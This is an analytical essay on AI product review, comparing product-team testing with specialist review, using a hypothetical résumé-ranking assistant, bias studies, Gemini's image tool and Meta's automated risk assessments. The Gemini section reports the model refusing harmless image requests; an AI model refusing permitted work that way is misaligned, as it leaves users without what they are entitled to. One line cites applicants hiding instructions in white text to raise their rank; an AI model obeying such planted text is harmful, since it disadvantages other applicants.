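# Policy, legal, civil rights and user research staff in AI product review, and the harms that product teams miss

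## Who reviews an AI product before launch and what they look for

AI product review is the process by which a company checks an AI system before releasing it to the public. The product team usually does most of the checking itself. This team consists of the engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers who create a feature and are judged on its success. Some companies also employ specialists in policy, law, civil or human rights, and user research to look for harms that the product team's tests miss.

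A hypothetical software company wants to sell employers an assistant that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The employer is the customer and a recruiter is the user. The applicants neither buy nor operate the assistant, but they have the most to lose. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, use "direct stakeholder" for anyone who uses a system or is directly affected by someone else's use of it, whether or not they are a customer. The researchers interviewed and ran workshops with 33 practitioners from ten product teams at three technology companies. One team was building a tool that picks out skills from résumés. Its five participants were a product manager, two designers and two technical staff, roughly the group that would build the ranking assistant.

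### What can go wrong

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), which draws on 172 articles and frameworks, sorts these harms into five groups. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a job, loan, home or other opportunity. The assistant would cause this kind of harm if it ranked men's résumés above those of equally qualified women. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. For example, searches for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women.

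A quality-of-service harm is poorer service for some groups. Speech recognition got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers in research that the same paper cites. This can turn into an allocative harm if the assistant transcribes video interviews, because a garbled transcript may lower an applicant's ranking. The remaining types of harm are interpersonal, such as breaches of privacy, and societal, such as the spread of misinformation.

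### How the product team tests

The product manager decides that the assistant is worth building and then tracks use and growth, such as how many recruiters open it each week, how many hours it saves them, and whether employers renew their contracts. Engineers and data scientists check for accuracy and failures, such as whether the assistant reads a two-column résumé properly, whether it gives the same applicant the same rank twice, and whether an applicant can get a higher rank by hiding an instruction to the model in white text.

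Their main tool is offline evaluation, a test of the model on prepared examples before users see it. For the assistant, the team might take 1,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have already graded and measure how often the assistant agrees with them. The test is inexpensive, and the team can repeat it after every change. But an overall score can hide poor results for a small group. If the assistant gets 95% right on 900 applications from native English speakers and 70% right on 100 from everyone else, its overall score is still 92.5%.

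The remedy is to measure the product's performance separately for each group, which Madaio and colleagues call a disaggregated evaluation. Their participants struggled to choose a performance measure, decide which groups to look at and find data about those groups. The answers used to score the product can also be wrong. If the recruiters who graded the old applications marked women down, an assistant that does the same will score well.

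Researchers can use paired résumés to test for bias without knowing the correct answers. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models identical résumés under different names and asked how qualified each candidate was, so a consistent gap suggests that the name affected the judgement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied a paired design to 14 models, with over 24,000 paired postings for each. It found that the older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. On race, an earlier preference for white applicants was replaced by either no gap or a preference for Black applicants of between 0.37 and 3.01 points. A team that switches its product to a newer model therefore has to test again, because the direction of the bias may have changed.

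The wording of a job advert can also affect how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports experiments on six models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Assertive, "agentic" wording lowered the scores of female candidates, with an effect size of 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. Coded hints of exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates far more, with effect sizes between 0.65 and 0.76. The models reacted mainly to an explicit label giving the candidate's demographic group. Real résumés seldom carry such a label, so the effect in practice may well be smaller. Still, a team that tests with only one advert could miss bias that appears with different wording.

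### What the specialists check

User researchers study how people use and experience a product through interviews, observation, diaries and surveys. To review the assistant, they would sit with recruiters and watch them use it. They might notice that recruiters stop reading after the tenth name, so the difference between rank 10 and rank 11 matters much more than the engineers assumed. They could also talk to applicants, including people who never got a reply. A dozen interviews can reveal a problem nobody had thought of and its cause, but they give little idea of how common it is.

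Lawyers check who could sue, under which law, and, for hiring software, whether the contract shifts the risk to the employer. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant alleges that screening tools from the software company Workday unlawfully rejected his applications to more than 100 jobs. The court held that Workday could plausibly count as the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring authority, according to Cooley (2024), a law firm, in *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*. Under that ruling, a vendor may be liable as well as the employer. The judge again let discrimination claims go ahead in June 2026, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. A class-action hearing is set for March 2027, according to the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230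 (2026) in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Civil rights staff check for discrimination as national law defines it. In the United States, the main statute for hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the doctrine most relevant to software is disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a rule that looks neutral can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever the employer intended. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court case, Griggs v. Duke Power. University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains the steps of a claim. If the assistant marks down gaps in employment, for example, a plaintiff would first show that this practice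 has a statistically significant effect on women. The employer could respond that an unbroken work record is job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff could still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another method, perhaps a short work test, that would serve it as well without the unequal effect.

This law is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the federal government currently interprets and applies them. The law firm Husch Blackwell, in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), advises employers not to rely on that opinion because it does not amend the statute or bind the courts, and applicants and state agencies can still sue. A civil rights reviewer therefore has to tell the product team that private plaintiffs can still sue over a harm that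 a federal agency may no longer pursue.

Human rights staff work from international standards, chiefly the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under these principles, a company's responsibility to respect human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws". It covers at least the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights and in the International Labour Organization's declaration on rights at work. The UNGP Reporting Framework's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* lists freedom of association and an end to discrimination in employment among those rights at work. If an employer in a country hostile to trade unions wanted the assistant to rank former union members lower, a human rights reviewer would object, even if local law permitted it and American civil rights law did not cover it.

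The usual method is a human rights impact assessment, a structured study of whose rights a product could affect, how severely, and how to prevent the harm. The United Nations principles call for one before launch and at intervals afterwards, in consultation with the people the product may affect, including those who never use it. Under the principles, companies should consider risks to these people as well as to the business, and judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be undone. Enforcement is weak because the principles create no new obligations in international law.

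Meta, the owner of Facebook, has had separate civil rights and human rights teams. About a year after the company set up the civil rights team, Austin reported in *Following Through on Meta's Civil Rights Audit Progress* that the team had nine full-time employees and had begun to develop Project Height, a process to help product teams assess civil rights concerns in new launches.

Policy staff write rules for acceptable behaviour. At Meta these included rules on veiled threats and mass harassment. For the ranking assistant, policy staff would decide what it should do when a recruiter asks which candidates are likely to have children soon, and whether employers may use it to pick people for redundancy. Engineers depend on these decisions more than they may realise, because a tester has no basis for marking an answer as a failure until somebody has written the rule.

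### Launch review and the A/B test

Before release, the assistant must pass launch review, a set of checks such as privacy, legal or safety review. Some checks require sign-off, a formal approval from a named function without which the launch should not go ahead. Typically the product team writes a description of the feature, its data and its test results, and the reviewers read it and ask questions. They can catch a test that nobody ran, a use of applicants' data that the privacy notice does not cover, or a conflict with the company's rules, but they will have trouble catching anything the product team did not know or did not write down.

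The company may then run an A/B test, in which half the recruiters get the assistant's ranking and the other half keep the old alphabetical list. By comparing how the two groups behave, the team can see whether recruiters follow the ranking and whether they fill posts faster with it, which prepared examples can't show.

The trial measures the recruiters, though. An applicant whom the assistant wrongly ranks 200th does nothing that the company would record, so the trial may look like a success in the data. It can also miss rare harms. If something goes badly wrong for one user in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that it won't happen at all in a trial with 5,000 users. A trial of a few weeks also can't show whether an employer's workforce has become less diverse two years later. And because the applicants are real, any harm that the trial detects has already happened to someone.

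### From volunteers to named roles

Few companies had people assigned to this work when researchers began to study it. The widest survey of the evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies. The researchers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found no new papers. The earliest study dates from 2019, and the search ended in August 2025. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, and only two ran controlled experiments.

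In the earlier studies, individual advocates did fairness work because they cared about it. Many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had sometimes found a bias "by happenstance" or started a check after a casual conversation at work, and some had instructions to respond to public scandals and not to look for problems. Studies from 2023 onwards describe in-house testing procedures and dedicated roles, including AI ethics specialists, policy analysts and user researchers assigned to responsible AI. For some staff, good documentation of a model's evaluation now counts towards their performance targets. Deng and colleagues call this change incomplete. They found companies, in hiring and other fields, that formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone with the expertise to do it.

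The trend is probably real, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most of it compares different people at different companies, and a researcher who recruits fairness specialists in 2024 will naturally hear about fairness teams. One study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that people around them now took AI ethics more seriously, which is evidence about attitudes more than jobs. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

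The samples have large gaps. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. The share with American participants is unclear because Deng and colleagues give it as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, not generative AI, and Deng and colleagues single out the leading AI laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as places that still need study. Researchers have mostly talked to machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and user experience researchers, and seldom to lawyers, policy staff, product managers or executives. Much of the evidence on how legal and policy staff affect a launch therefore comes from companies' own accounts, former employees and court records.

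People hold three main views on who should check AI products for harms. Some want companies to add specialists to product review, arguing that specialists find harms that builders do not think to test for. Others would leave the decision with the product team and give it better automated checks, since the builders know the system best and can fix it fastest. A third group would rely on regulators, courts, journalists and independent researchers, because everyone inside the company works for an employer that wants to launch.

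## The case for adding specialists to product review

The case for specialists rests on the claim that engineers with the same training, even careful ones, tend to miss the same things. If so, a company that adds another engineer to a review will find fewer new problems than it expects. Much of the evidence comes from older software research, in which experimenters counted how many flaws different people found in the same design.

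### How many problems a group finds

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, pooled 11 studies of usability problems, the features of a design that confuse its users or slow them down. In five studies, researchers watched people use the software. In the other six, evaluators inspected the design and listed the problems they saw. On average, n people together find this many problems:

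N(1 − (1 − λ)^n)

Here N is the total number of problems and λ (lambda) is the probability that one person finds a given problem. One person misses it with probability 1 − λ. If n people find problems independently of each other, they all miss it with probability (1 − λ)^n, so at least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − λ)^n.

Across the studies, λ averaged 0.31 and N averaged 41. With those values, one person finds about 13 of the 41 problems, three people find 28, five find 35 and ten find 40. But λ varied widely, from 0.12 for a suite of office programs to 0.58 for experts inspecting a telephone banking service.

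According to the formula, a company can find more problems just by adding evaluators. Nielsen and Landauer calculated that a medium-to-large project should use as many as 16, assuming that each evaluator costs about $600 and each problem found saves about $15,000.

All this assumes that evaluators find problems independently of one another. Nielsen and Landauer thought that was reasonable for evaluators who inspect a design separately, though they saw signs of a small overlap in their data. But two people who never discuss a design may still miss the same problems because they took the same courses and worked on the same kinds of product.

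### Giving reviewers different roles

One way to reduce the overlap is to give each reviewer a different job. Basili, Green and colleagues tested this in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* with professional developers at a NASA software laboratory. The developers looked for planted errors in requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. In perspective-based reading, one person reads as a tester and writes tests for each requirement, another reads as a designer and sketches a design, and a third reads as a user and drafts a manual.

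Each developer first read documents in the usual way, then learned one of the roles and read different documents. The researchers pooled the individual results into simulated teams of three. In the main run, in 1995, teams with roles found 62.4% of the errors in two documents, one for a cash machine and one for a parking garage, compared with 48.2% for teams without roles. On NASA's flight software, the rate rose from 79.3% to 85.3%. A smaller pilot in 1994 found gains of about nine points and one point, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

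These results are weaker evidence for the value of variety than they seem. On the everyday documents, the average individual went from finding 24.6% of errors to 32.1%, an improvement of about 30%, roughly the same as the teams'. Much of the gain therefore came from each person reading more closely. Everyone also used the new method second, so practice may have helped.

In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000), Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested whether the roles find different errors. They gave 30 students at Lund University in Sweden the same two everyday documents, with ten students in each role, and found no significant difference between the errors each role found. Of the 24 errors found in the parking garage document, 21 were found by students in at least two roles. Some overlap is likely with ten readers per role, and their simulation showed that the test could reliably detect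 only fairly large differences, of 20 to 30 percentage points. Even so, this is a poor result for a method whose purpose is to reduce overlap.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Regnell and colleagues list three, including the NASA one, that compared perspective-based reading with unguided reading, and perspective-based reading did better in all three. Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, pooled the available experiments and found no clear benefit. Teams with roles did better than teams with no guidance but worse than teams with checklists, and there were strong signs that researchers' preferences had affected the results. A study by He and Carver, however, found that teams with roles did better than teams with a checklist.

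In all of these experiments, the researchers gave different instructions to similar people. A developer told to read as a user still has only a developer's knowledge, so the weak results may mean that an assigned role is a poor substitute for relevant knowledge.

Two other experiments compared people whose backgrounds actually differed. Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, had more than 70 professionals at Microsoft inspect a requirements document. Those with degrees unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than the computer science graduates. A higher degree or more years in industry made no significant difference, but experience writing requirements helped. Albayrak and Carver (2014), in *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections*,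 repeated the experiment with 69 developers at three Turkish companies and again found that people with degrees in other fields did better.

That gives some support to the first view, but someone who gets a software job without a software degree may be unusually able or unusually good at reading documents. The experiments also measured individuals, so they do not show whether a mixed team finds more than a team of only the best individuals.

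### Why similar reviewers fall short of the formula

*Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) shows blind spots more clearly because it recorded who found each problem. Nielsen gave three groups the transcript of a call to an automated telephone banking service, in which a customer tries and fails to move $1,000 between accounts. The groups were 31 computer science students with no training in interface design, 19 usability specialists, and 14 usability specialists who also knew telephone systems. The average student found 22% of the 16 problems, the average usability specialist 41%, and the average specialist in both fields 60%.

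Five students together found 51% of the problems, and it took 14 to get past 75%. If the students had found problems independently, and every problem had been equally easy to find, five would have found 71% and 14 would have found 97%.

The students kept finding the same problems. About two-thirds noticed that the service let customers enter every detail of a transfer before telling them it was not allowed. None noticed that the prompts switched between "press" and "enter" for the same action, but 32% of the usability specialists and 57% of the specialists in both fields did. Nielsen and Landauer fitted their formula to the students' results alone and estimated that there were 12 problems in total. A team of similar reviewers can therefore miss problems and underestimate how many it has missed.

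The comparison probably overstates the specialists' advantage. Nielsen wrote the list of problems himself and added others that the evaluators reported, without testing whether each one troubled real users. The students had also taken only one programming course, so they were less experienced in general as well as untrained in usability.

An invented example shows how shared blind spots could affect a review of the ranking assistant. Suppose the assistant causes ten harms. Six are technical, such as ranking the same applicant differently on a second attempt. The other four are contextual, meaning that a reviewer must know something about the law or the people affected to recognise them. One of these is marking applicants down for gaps in employment, which may exclude more women than men.

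An engineer finds each technical harm with probability 0.5 and each contextual harm with probability 0.05. The average across the ten harms is 0.32, close to Nielsen and Landauer's 0.31. With that average, the formula predicts that three engineers will find 6.9 harms. A specialist finds each technical harm with probability 0.1 and each contextual harm with probability 0.5. The table shows separate results for the two kinds of harm, calculated by multiplying each reviewer's chance of missing a harm.

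| Team | Technical harms found | Contextual harms found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three engineers | 6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.250 | 4 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.571 | 5.821 |
| Two engineers and one specialist | 6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 4.650 | 4 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5) = 2.195 | 6.845 |

Three engineers find 5.8 harms on average, about one fewer than the formula predicts. The mixed team finds 6.8, with 0.6 fewer technical harms and 1.6 more contextual harms than the engineers find.

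Three engineers and one specialist would find 7.6 harms, as many as ten engineers would. The specialist working alone would find only 2.6, compared with 3.2 for an engineer, so a company that chose reviewers by their individual scores would pick the third engineer over the specialist. Three specialists with no engineer would find only 5.1.

Different numbers would reverse the result:

- If only one of the ten harms were contextual, three engineers would do better. With two contextual harms, the teams would be almost exactly level.
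- If the specialist found contextual harms with a probability below about 0.22, the third engineer would be the better choice.
- If a technical harm were on average more than 2.7 times as serious as a contextual one, the technical harms that the mixed team misses would outweigh the contextual ones it gains.

Nobody can look these numbers up for a real product. The number of contextual harms is especially hard to estimate for a company that has never had a specialist in its reviews, for the same reason that the students' results pointed to 12 problems.

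### What each specialist knows

The specialist's 0.5 in the example reflects knowledge that engineers have had little reason to acquire. Civil rights staff and lawyers know which groups the law protects and what decided earlier cases. An engineer who tests the assistant for bias by sex and race may not think of age, although US federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination. A lawyer who has worked on such cases would ask whether the assistant reads an applicant's graduation year.

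Policy staff know how people get around rules. Suppose the assistant refuses to guess which candidates are likely to have children. A recruiter can instead ask which of them could travel every week for the next five years without interruption. An engineer may mark the refusal as a pass. Someone who has enforced rules against harassment, and seen people replace banned words with code words, would try the second question too.

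Human rights staff look for people who are affected but never use the product. A résumé, for example, may contain the names and telephone numbers of referees, who have not applied for or agreed to anything. Human rights staff may also know who faces discrimination in a particular country. In India a surname can reveal a person's caste, and a test that uses only names typical of Black and white Americans would miss caste bias. Madaio and colleagues found that teams building AI for large-scale use lacked this local knowledge, and that commercial pressure led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

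User researchers learn how people use a product outside of testing. For example, a busy recruiter might copy the assistant's score into an applicant's file, where a hiring manager mistakes it for an exam result. The offline evaluation doesn't cover the manager, who has never used the assistant.

General expertise may not be enough, though. In the telephone banking study, the menu gave the number before the option, as in "three for transfers", so callers had to remember a number before they knew whether they wanted it. The order matters much less on a screen. Only 11% of the usability specialists noticed the problem, compared with 71% of those who also knew telephone systems. Similarly, a civil rights lawyer who has never worked on ranking software may miss many problems, so specialists and engineers have to learn from each other.

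### Whose priorities the review reflects

Reviewers may also disagree about which harms matter. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed a sample of 516 people matched to the US population, 607 US crowdworkers, and 140 people in the US who work on AI. These counts exclude respondents who failed attention checks.

Respondents first chose the five they considered most important from 12 values for AI systems, such as privacy, fairness and safety. They then rated how important particular values were in four settings: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting whether applicants will repay loans, a company matching advertisements to viewers, and a film streaming service. Finally, they decided which value should take priority when two conflicted.

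In the national sample, 76% of people put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated the values as less important on average, especially privacy, safety and performance. When fairness conflicted with performance, the national sample split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness.

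Practitioners gave less weight than the public did to privacy, safety and how well the system works. This doesn't fit the idea that engineers care about accuracy and need somebody else to care about fairness. A company that hired only fairness specialists could leave those gaps open.

Hiring a wider range of engineers would probably close only part of the difference. Women and Black respondents rated the values as more important than others did, and both groups were less common among the practitioners than in the national sample. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the national sample, while Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these demographic differences explain about 15% of the gap in ratings.

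Respondents familiar with user research rated most of the values higher, though only by about 5% of the scale. Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference. User research may teach people to take these values more seriously, or it may attract people who already do.

The practitioner sample is weak. Of the original 175, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and reported their own expertise, so they may not be typical of people who build AI. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI agents, points out that the survey gives little information about why people prefer one value over another. The survey also doesn't show that someone who ranks privacy highly is better at spotting a privacy problem. And a lawyer's priorities may differ from the public's as much as an engineer's do. User researchers have the best claim to bring the public's priorities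 into a review, because their job is to ask people.

### Whether a checklist would do as well

Engineers could reply that specialists should write down what they know. A civil rights lawyer would list the protected groups, policy staff would list the known ways people get around each rule, and engineers would work through the lists before every launch. In the invented example, three engineers would do as well as two engineers and a specialist if a checklist raised each engineer's chance of finding a contextual harm from 0.05 to about 0.24. This would be true even if the mixed team used the checklist too.

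The inspection experiments give this reply some support. In Ciolkowski's pooled results, readers with checklists did better than readers with assigned roles, although two of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues describe found that readers with a checklist did no better than readers with no guidance. A checklist might well work better than telling an engineer to think like a lawyer.

A checklist is less convincing as a replacement for someone who has the knowledge. In the telephone banking study, evaluators judged a design against a short list of recognised principles. Nielsen's list has nine, including consistency. The design used both "press" and "enter" for the same action, which plainly breaks that principle, yet all 31 students missed it.

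AI teams have had similar trouble. The teams Madaio and colleagues studied struggled to plan fairness tests even with a structured process and prompts for each choice. Many of their difficulties came from having too little contact with affected people or experts in the subject. The researchers encouraged the teams to continue between the two workshops, but none of the seven that returned two to six weeks later had discussed the topics again. Deng and colleagues found that toolkits and guidelines had become more common across the industry, but that practitioners still lacked training and the tools often didn't suit their products.

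Answering a checklist question such as "Which groups could this harm?" takes the knowledge that the checklist was supposed to replace. A narrower question works better. For example, an engineer can test in an afternoon whether the assistant lowers an applicant's score for a two-year gap in employment, and can repeat the test after every change to the model. Someone must first know that such gaps matter, but the company needs that person's insight only once.

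Specialists should therefore add less to a review as a company turns old findings into routine tests, and more again when the product, its users or the country where it is sold changes. A company selling its tenth résumé tool to American employers may need little more than a good set of tests. If it takes the same tool to India, it needs someone who knows that surnames there can reveal caste.

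## The case for letting product teams decide, with automated checks

People who want product teams to make launch decisions can accept that a civil rights lawyer or a user researcher knows things that engineers don't. But they object to making every release wait for that person's approval. They would rather have specialists turn what they know into rules and tests, let software apply them, and hold the product team responsible for the result.

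### Why the builders should decide

The product team knows the system best. If the engineers behind the ranking assistant changed how it reads dates last week, they know that applicants with gaps in employment may now get different scores. A reviewer with a two-page description of the release may not know about the change. The team also sees the results of its A/B tests, which OpenAI, for one, has relied on to decide what to release. If a change turns out to be bad, the team can often withdraw it within minutes.

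Separate review also takes time. Suppose the assistant's team makes 40 small changes a year and each one waits five working days for approval. That adds up to 200 working days of waiting, most of it for changes that could not hurt anybody. The team might respond by combining ten changes into one release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem. If reviewers first see a feature when it is nearly finished, a serious objection means rebuilding it.

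Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) found some support for letting product teams decide in *Accelerate*, which draws on more than 23,000 survey responses from people who work in software. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes more slowly, and their changes failed just as often. But the book counts a failure as something like an outage or a change that the team had to reverse, and a system that ranks women below equally qualified men can run for years without either.

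Companies have already automated the approval of some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta built because AI tools were producing code faster than engineers could check it. RADAR scores each change for risk, has a language model review those that score low enough, and approves the ones that pass. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and approved more than 331,000 of them for use. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common.

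RADAR handles the changes that already looked safest, so it would have a better record even if its review added nothing. Still, the record suggests that Meta can tell which code changes are unlikely to break its products. The practice is spreading. PyTorch, an open-source project for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar systems that still have people review risky changes, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Harm to people is harder to score, because a wrongly rejected applicant, unlike a crashed server, usually leaves no record that software can learn from.

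A second approver can also make the first one careless. Suppose a release has 100 faults, and a team that expects no further check finds 80 of them. If a reviewer then finds half of the other 20, the company catches 90. But if the team relaxes because it expects a review, and finds only 60, the reviewer finds half of the remaining 40 and the total falls back to 80. If the team relaxes any further, the two checks together catch fewer faults than the team would have caught alone. If the reviewer is a specialist such as a lawyer, a smaller drop in the team's effort could be enough to cause a loss, since a lawyer is unlikely to catch the technical faults that the engineers have stopped looking for.

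Any estimate of how much teams relax in practice is a guess, because Deng and colleagues found almost no controlled experiments. A company can also limit the problem by holding the product team responsible for harms no matter who approved the launch.

### Google's Gemini and fixes that cause harm

Specialists may also ask for changes that make a product worse. People who argue this often cite Google's chatbot, Gemini. In early February 2024, Google added a feature that generated images of people, then suspended it about three weeks later. Users had posted its pictures of a female pope, Black Founding Fathers and a dark-skinned soldier in Nazi Germany's army, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). The tool had also refused many requests for pictures of white people.

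In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid problems with earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may well want that range, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, wants a picture that matches the request.

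Google tuned its image model to show a variety of people but did not account for requests where variety made the picture false. The model also became more cautious over time than Google intended and began refusing harmless requests. The tuning was a response to a real representational harm, though. Researchers had found that many image datasets contain mostly white people and that some show most doctors as men.

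Neither Raghavan's post nor the memo that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent to staff identifies who asked for the tuning, who decided how strong it should be, or who approved the release. They also don't say whether anyone tried historical requests before launch. Fairness specialists may have asked for variety everywhere, or product managers may have wanted it to avoid bad publicity about stereotypes. A specialist may also have warned about historical pictures without anyone acting on the warning. Gemini is therefore not proof that specialists do harm, because that assumes the first explanation is true. The claim that it proves Google needed more specialists rests on an equally unproven assumption.

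Pichai promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming" (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Engineers could do this extra checking before launch as easily as specialists could. Running 200 requests for which the historical record shows who should appear, such as requests for popes or Founding Fathers, would probably have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

So a safeguard needs its own test. Any harm a safeguard creates also reduces the benefit of adding a specialist. In the invented review of ten harms, two engineers and a specialist found about one more harm than three engineers did. If the company fixes everything its reviewers find, and the specialist's fixes create one new, similarly serious harm, that advantage disappears.

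Specialists can also approve something harmful. An internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Both writers work at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes automated risk review, so this example counts against their position.

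The Gemini pictures later influenced American policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers large language models that federal agencies buy. The order doesn't name Google, but it cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Google acknowledges that it tuned Gemini for variety, but describes the inaccurate pictures as a mistake.

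Under the order, agencies may buy only models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order opposes, for example, manipulating how races or sexes appear in a model's output. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and doesn't fix the problem in time may have to pay for removing its model.

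The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to everyone else, and it leaves them to choose who reviews their products. But it makes a clumsy correction riskier. A specialist who wants pictures of doctors to include more women now has to ask whether the change could lose the company a government contract. That risk gives product managers a new reason to consult a lawyer, and it may make them less willing to accept advice on fairness.

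### How Meta's automated review works

Meta has gone furthest in public towards putting product teams in charge. For years its staff reviewed nearly every new feature on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as privacy breaches, harm to children and the spread of false content, and had to approve it before it could reach users. In early 2025 the company decided that product teams would get "the final say over what privacy risks are acceptable", according to The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases*, as quoted by Social Media Today.

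That May, Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The new process had four steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases software returns an "instant decision", which identifies areas of risk and lists requirements for dealing with them.
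3. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met those requirements.
4. People review the project by hand in some cases, for example if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. The product team makes that call.

Suppose a team wants to tell users when a friend is nearby. The team states on a questionnaire that the feature uses location, and the automated check requires users to agree to share it. The team adds a consent screen and launches. Someone who has worked on domestic abuse would ask what happens when a violent partner picks up the phone and taps "agree". If the questionnaire has no question about that, and the team doesn't think of it, the project may never reach anyone who would raise it.

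Users in the European Union may keep more of the old protection than users in the United States. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland kept decisions and oversight for products and data in the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly than American law does.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the change would "simplify decision-making". The company said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, people still handled "novel and complex issues", and it audited the automated decisions. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, argued more generally that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in a given time. She added that people must check the AI.

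Former staff objected mostly to the incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted that automation could streamline reviews if Meta didn't push it too far. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders scrutinise every Meta launch and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

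These critics have reasons to defend work that they or their colleagues used to do, and several spoke anonymously. But Krieger's point about incentives doesn't depend on trusting him, because Meta evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch and now lets those teams decide whether to ask for a slower review.

The company's phrase "low-risk decisions" is harder to assess. The documents show that Meta was considering automation in AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Most changes in a sensitive area can still be trivial, such as correcting a typo in a safety notice for teenagers, but somebody has to tell the trivial changes from the others.

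Meta has also disputed how much the software decides. In June 2025 Rob Sherman, who leads its work on AI policy and privacy compliance, wrote that the tool flags the legal and policy requirements that apply to a product and does not make decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. His account can be consistent with the "instant decision" in the documents, because the software may decide which requirements apply and the team may then decide that it has met them. If so, nobody outside the team has judged the risk of that particular product.

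### The launches that nobody refers

A process like this is weakest at the point where product teams' own answers determine which launches get human review. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 launches, 20 carry a serious risk. The teams' answers send 100 launches to human reviewers, including 12 of the 20. The software handles the other 900, including the remaining 8. However good the reviewers are, they can catch at most 12 serious risks, because they never see the others.

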